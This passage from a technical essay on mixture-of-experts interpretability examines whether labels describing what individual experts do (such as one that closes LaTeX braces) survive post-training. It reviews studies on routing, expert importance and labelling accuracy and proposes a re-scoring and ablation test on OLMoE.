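Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show when such rerouting matters. They kept a model's weights fixed and, for one token in one layer, replaced the selected experts with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. They then recorded the probability the model gave to the next token in correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. In OLMoE's last layer, the choice of experts made almost no difference when the alternatives gave the next token an average probability above 90%. When that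 average was 50% or less, the best set raised the probability from 57.3% to 78.1%.

Yoon and colleagues picked the best set of experts using the next token, which a real router cannot see, so a real router is not expected to achieve the same gain. Even so, the pattern suggests that rerouting would matter little where the next token is nearly certain, such as a closing brace, and more where the model is unsure. They also trained only the last router of Qwen3-30B-A3B and of GPT-OSS-20B, and this changed both models' results on competition mathematics. Training a router can therefore change an expert's effect on the output without changing the expert itself.

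Suppose the same symbols still reach expert 17, but training has changed its weights. Say it used to add 1.5 to the closing brace's score, multiplying the brace's odds by about 4.5, and now adds 0.2, multiplying them by about 1.2. The claim about which tokens the expert receives would still be true, and a measure of routing drift would show no change. ESFT can cause this because it retrains the experts a task uses most while keeping the routers frozen.

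Even with the same weights, expert 17 may promote something else if training changes the hidden states it receives.

Finally, another expert may take over expert 17's role. Suppose the base model gives a closing brace a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 without expert 17. After training, expert 40 also promotes closing braces, and the probability is 0.92 with expert 17 and 0.90 without it. Expert 17 still receives the same tokens and produces the same output, but removing it now barely changes the probability. Because expert 17 is in the last layer, only other experts in that layer or information already in the hidden state can compensate for its removal.

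Models seem to differ in how well they compensate for losing important experts. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked the ten most important experts for geography questions. Mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the correct answer is nearer the top of the model's predictions, fell by 76% in OLMoE and by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to Qwen1.5-MoE's shared experts, which OLMoE lacks, but the two models also differ in depth and training.

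The expert's rank among those selected also matters. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the effects of replacing a token's top-ranked expert and replacing all its other selected experts together. In Mixtral and a DeepSeek model, replacing the top-ranked expert did more harm in every layer tested. In OLMoE's last layer, replacing the other seven raised the loss by 0.085 more than replacing the top-ranked expert did. If the OLMoE result holds for formulas, expert 17's effect in that layer depends heavily on which experts run alongside it.

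### The case for and against transfer

The best evidence that interpretations still hold comes from OLMoE. Zhou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning barely changed the ranking of its experts by importance, with a correlation of 0.989, and changed the ranking of neurons only slightly more. The chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE also used its experts at rates similar to the base model's. Both results would be surprising if training had changed what many experts do.

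Labels like expert 17's may still hold after post-training, because chat models still write formulas and the training signal from a token shrinks as the model becomes more certain of it. Training therefore puts little pressure on a base model that already closes its braces correctly to change how it does so. If so, labels for grammar and formatting should outlast labels for things that post-training deliberately changes, such as tone or refusals, but nobody has tested this.

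Further training can change a model enough to make many labels from the base model wrong. Lee and colleagues found that Moonlight kept fewer than half of each token's original experts after training on one subject. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a quarter to two-fifths of the most frequently active neurons were different in the chat version.

But neither side's evidence shows whether an expert's label still holds after training. Even with a correlation of 0.989 among 64 experts, one expert could have fallen 21 places in the ranking if the others kept their order. Zhou and colleagues' importance score also depends on the length of a neuron's output vector but not its direction. If training reversed the output vectors of expert 17's neurons, the expert would suppress closing braces instead of promoting them, but its importance score would stay the same.

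Experts can change internally even when the routing load across them stays nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints from OLMoE's pretraining, one layer and one kind of text at a time. They picked out 240 cases in which at most 5% of the routing load had moved between experts but the neuron ranking had changed considerably. On separate text, 209 of the 240 cases met both conditions again.

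Low overlap also doesn't show that a label has become wrong, because overlap is averaged over all tokens and a label may concern very few of them. Suppose formulas make up 2% of a text and training leaves their routing unchanged. If the other tokens keep 46% of their experts, the overall overlap is 0.47, about the same as Moonlight's, even though the token claim about expert 17 is still correct. A change in neurons is inconclusive too, since different neurons can produce the same combined output.

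*Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compared versions of Mixtral and OLMoE that had different parts fine-tuned on the same data. For each model, the fine-tuned versions were closer to one another in expert utilisation than to the original. A label that holds when re-tested in one fine-tuned version may therefore be more likely to hold in the others than a label taken straight from the base model. But this result, too, concerns utilisation and doesn't test the labels directly.

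### Were the original labels accurate?

Asking whether an expert's label still holds after post-training is useful only if the label was good on the base model. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that Herbst and colleagues' labelling method did much worse under a stricter test. Its average F1 score was 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b, and 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow. On OLMoE, the method did worse than a simple list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert, which scored 0.342.

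The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, so a scorer that accepted everything would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives, so the same scorer would get 0.26. Their scorer also had to find a specific match in context, whereas the instructions used by Herbst and colleagues allowed a looser fit.

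The tests differ most in which text they use. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 of the two million in the original sample. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label on the 40 snippets that drew the expert's strongest responses. Lasy and colleagues counted a snippet as a positive example if any of its tokens reached the expert, however weakly the expert responded. A label could describe an expert's strongest outputs well and still fail to predict most of the tokens it receives. The low scores are therefore evidence that the labels don't predict which tokens an expert receives, but little evidence about whether they describe its outputs.

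Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have no single theme. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one theme should have all 20 features in a single group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. In OLMoE's last layer, the average was 10.8 groups. One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

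This count weights the strongest feature and the twentieth equally, so an expert with one dominant role and many minor ones would also look scattered. But expert 17, in the same layer, receives a broad mix of tokens. Closing LaTeX may be its strongest effect but only a small part of what it does.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* argues that an expert's apparent speciality reflects how the model arranges its hidden states, an arrangement that need not follow human categories. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. Tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same expert.

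One experiment took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 models, and ran them through three MoE models. It compared the experts that processed 80% of each solution's tokens. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of these experts, which was no more than solutions to different problems by the same model shared. The style of the model that wrote the solution apparently affected routing as much as the mathematics did.

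That is a serious problem for a label like "algebra", but less of one for "closes LaTeX braces". Different writers may use different notation for the same problem, and a label about notation would correctly predict different routing. The objection still matters for transfer, because if routing follows the arrangement of hidden states, any training that rearranges them can change which tokens an expert receives.

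The same work found that routing on a prompt poorly predicts routing on the answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it much more on text that included answers. Labels made from web snippets could miss expert roles that appear only when a chat model answers.

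Zhou and colleagues question whether the whole expert is the right unit to interpret. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different kinds shared 15–24%. Neurons that mattered for only one kind were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other kinds, so a single label per expert would not distinguish these roles.

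The format of the text also affected which neurons were selected. For the same subject, the neurons selected on multiple-choice questions and on longer written answers overlapped by 35%, compared with 61–67% between two samples in the same format. A label made on plain text might therefore fail on chat text even if training had changed nothing.

### What survives these objections

Olson and colleagues show that routing responds to meaning. They compared 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, used in either the same sense or different ones, such as carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. In all six models they tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the experts selected for the word overlapped more between the two sentences when its sense was the same. In another test, they replaced a word with a close synonym or a word of different meaning, and the models routed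 the synonym to more of the original word's experts.

The differences were small, a few hundredths on the chance-corrected overlap score, and were clearest in the middle layers. The result is compatible with the geometric objection, because the router's input is the hidden states, which encode meaning. It shows that meaning influences which experts run, including in chat-trained models, but it does not show that any one expert has a single meaning.

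Lasy and colleagues describe each expert through its 45 most predictive features. For each feature, they show the label-writing model examples that contain it, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. The resulting labels list several distinct roles. They scored 0.602 on OLMoE and 0.492 on gpt-oss-20b, better than the original method in every layer tested. Experts can therefore be described reasonably well if the description can have several parts.

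A label with several parts can become only partly wrong after post-training. For example, an expert might keep its role in C code but lose its role in recipes. A re-test should therefore check each part separately. Lasy and colleagues' scores cover only the token claim, so their method would have to be combined with a test of outputs and effects.

### Re-scoring old labels on the tuned model

OLMoE is the obvious model for a direct test because its base and post-trained versions are both public. Herbst and colleagues have published their labels, scores and trigger–target cases, and their code, most of which runs on two consumer graphics cards. The first step would be to repeat the original scoring on the base model. If the scores didn't match the published ones, the labels might have come from a different release.

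Researchers would then run the same tokens through the base and tuned models using the same software. The text should include web pages like those used to write the labels, as well as chat prompts and saved answers, with and without the chat template. Otherwise, a label could appear to hold only because the test left out text on which the tuned model behaves differently.

To test whether an expert's old label still holds after tuning, the scorer needs snippets on which the expert is active in the tuned model. Rescoring the label on the base model's snippets would give the same score however training had changed the expert, because neither the label nor the text would have changed. The new snippets should include both the expert's strongest responses and a random sample of the tokens it receives, because the two can give very different scores.

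Testing whether an expert's label still holds after fine-tuning requires keeping the label fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the same principle to a dense model, Gemma 3 1B. It examines fine-tuned versions with sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, so any change in the autoencoders' features must come from the fine-tuned model and not from retraining the autoencoders.

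If an expert's old label scores lower on the tuned model, a new label written from the tuned model's examples can help explain why. For example, expert 17's old label might score 0.60 on the base model and 0.40 on the tuned one. If the new label scores 0.60 on the tuned model, the expert's role has changed and the old label is out of date. If the new label also scores 0.40, the expert may have become harder to describe with any label.

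The test also needs a measure of noise. With only ten positive snippets, missing one lowers a perfect F1 score to 0.95, and a second label written for the same base expert may score differently by chance. Researchers could write several labels for each base expert from different samples of text, then check whether the drop in score on the tuned model is larger than the variation in score between labels. They could also swap labels between experts in the same layer to measure how well a wrong label scores.

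### Re-measuring effects and finding the cause

The published trigger–target cases can be run on both models to see whether the trigger still reaches the expert and whether the expert still promotes the target. Testing the effect claim requires removing the expert. For a target word *w*, its effect is

$$D = \ln p(w \mid \text{expert present}) - \ln p(w \mid \text{expert removed})$$

In the example where expert 40 learns to close braces, *D* for expert 17 falls from ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 to ln(0.92/0.90) = 0.02. Researchers should remove the expert once by setting its output to zero and once by letting the router select the next-ranked expert in its place. A large effect with the first method and a small one with the second would mean that an unselected expert can fill in. To find an expert that has already taken over, they could rank all the experts in the layer by their contribution to the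 target in each model.

Router training can also give experts new roles, so the removal test should include experts that were not labelled on the base model. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) tuned the routers of OLMoE and another model, which made both models better at using information in the prompt. It then masked the experts that the tuned routers favoured to test how much those experts mattered.

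If a label fails, the swap test that Wang, Gu and colleagues used on merged models can show why. Suppose passing each model's hidden states through both routers sends these shares of formula symbols to expert 17:

| | Base router | Tuned router |
|---|---|---|
| Base hidden states | 80% | 75% |
| Tuned hidden states | 40% | 70% |

Training lowered the share from 80% to 70%. On the tuned model's hidden states, the base router would have sent most of the symbols elsewhere, but the router's training largely made up for this by raising the share by 30 points. On the base model's hidden states, the tuned router lowers the share by 5 points, which makes it seem responsible for half the loss.

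*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) argues that researchers should test any change in a model's later layers after the earlier layers of both the base model and the tuned one, because the change may work only in combination with the tuned model's earlier layers. By the same reasoning, swapping the router under only one set of hidden states would miss this kind of dependence.

The same procedure works for the claim about the expert's output. Passing both sets of hidden states through the base and tuned versions of expert 17 would separate a change in its weights from a change in its input. To measure how a changed selection affects the next word, researchers could run one model with the other's expert selection at a single layer, as Yoon and colleagues did with their alternative sets. Swapping every router at once would measure a combined effect instead, because one changed selection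 can lead to others.

Anyone who only needs to know what the experts in a post-trained model do can skip the comparison with the base model and label those experts directly, as Lasy and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b.
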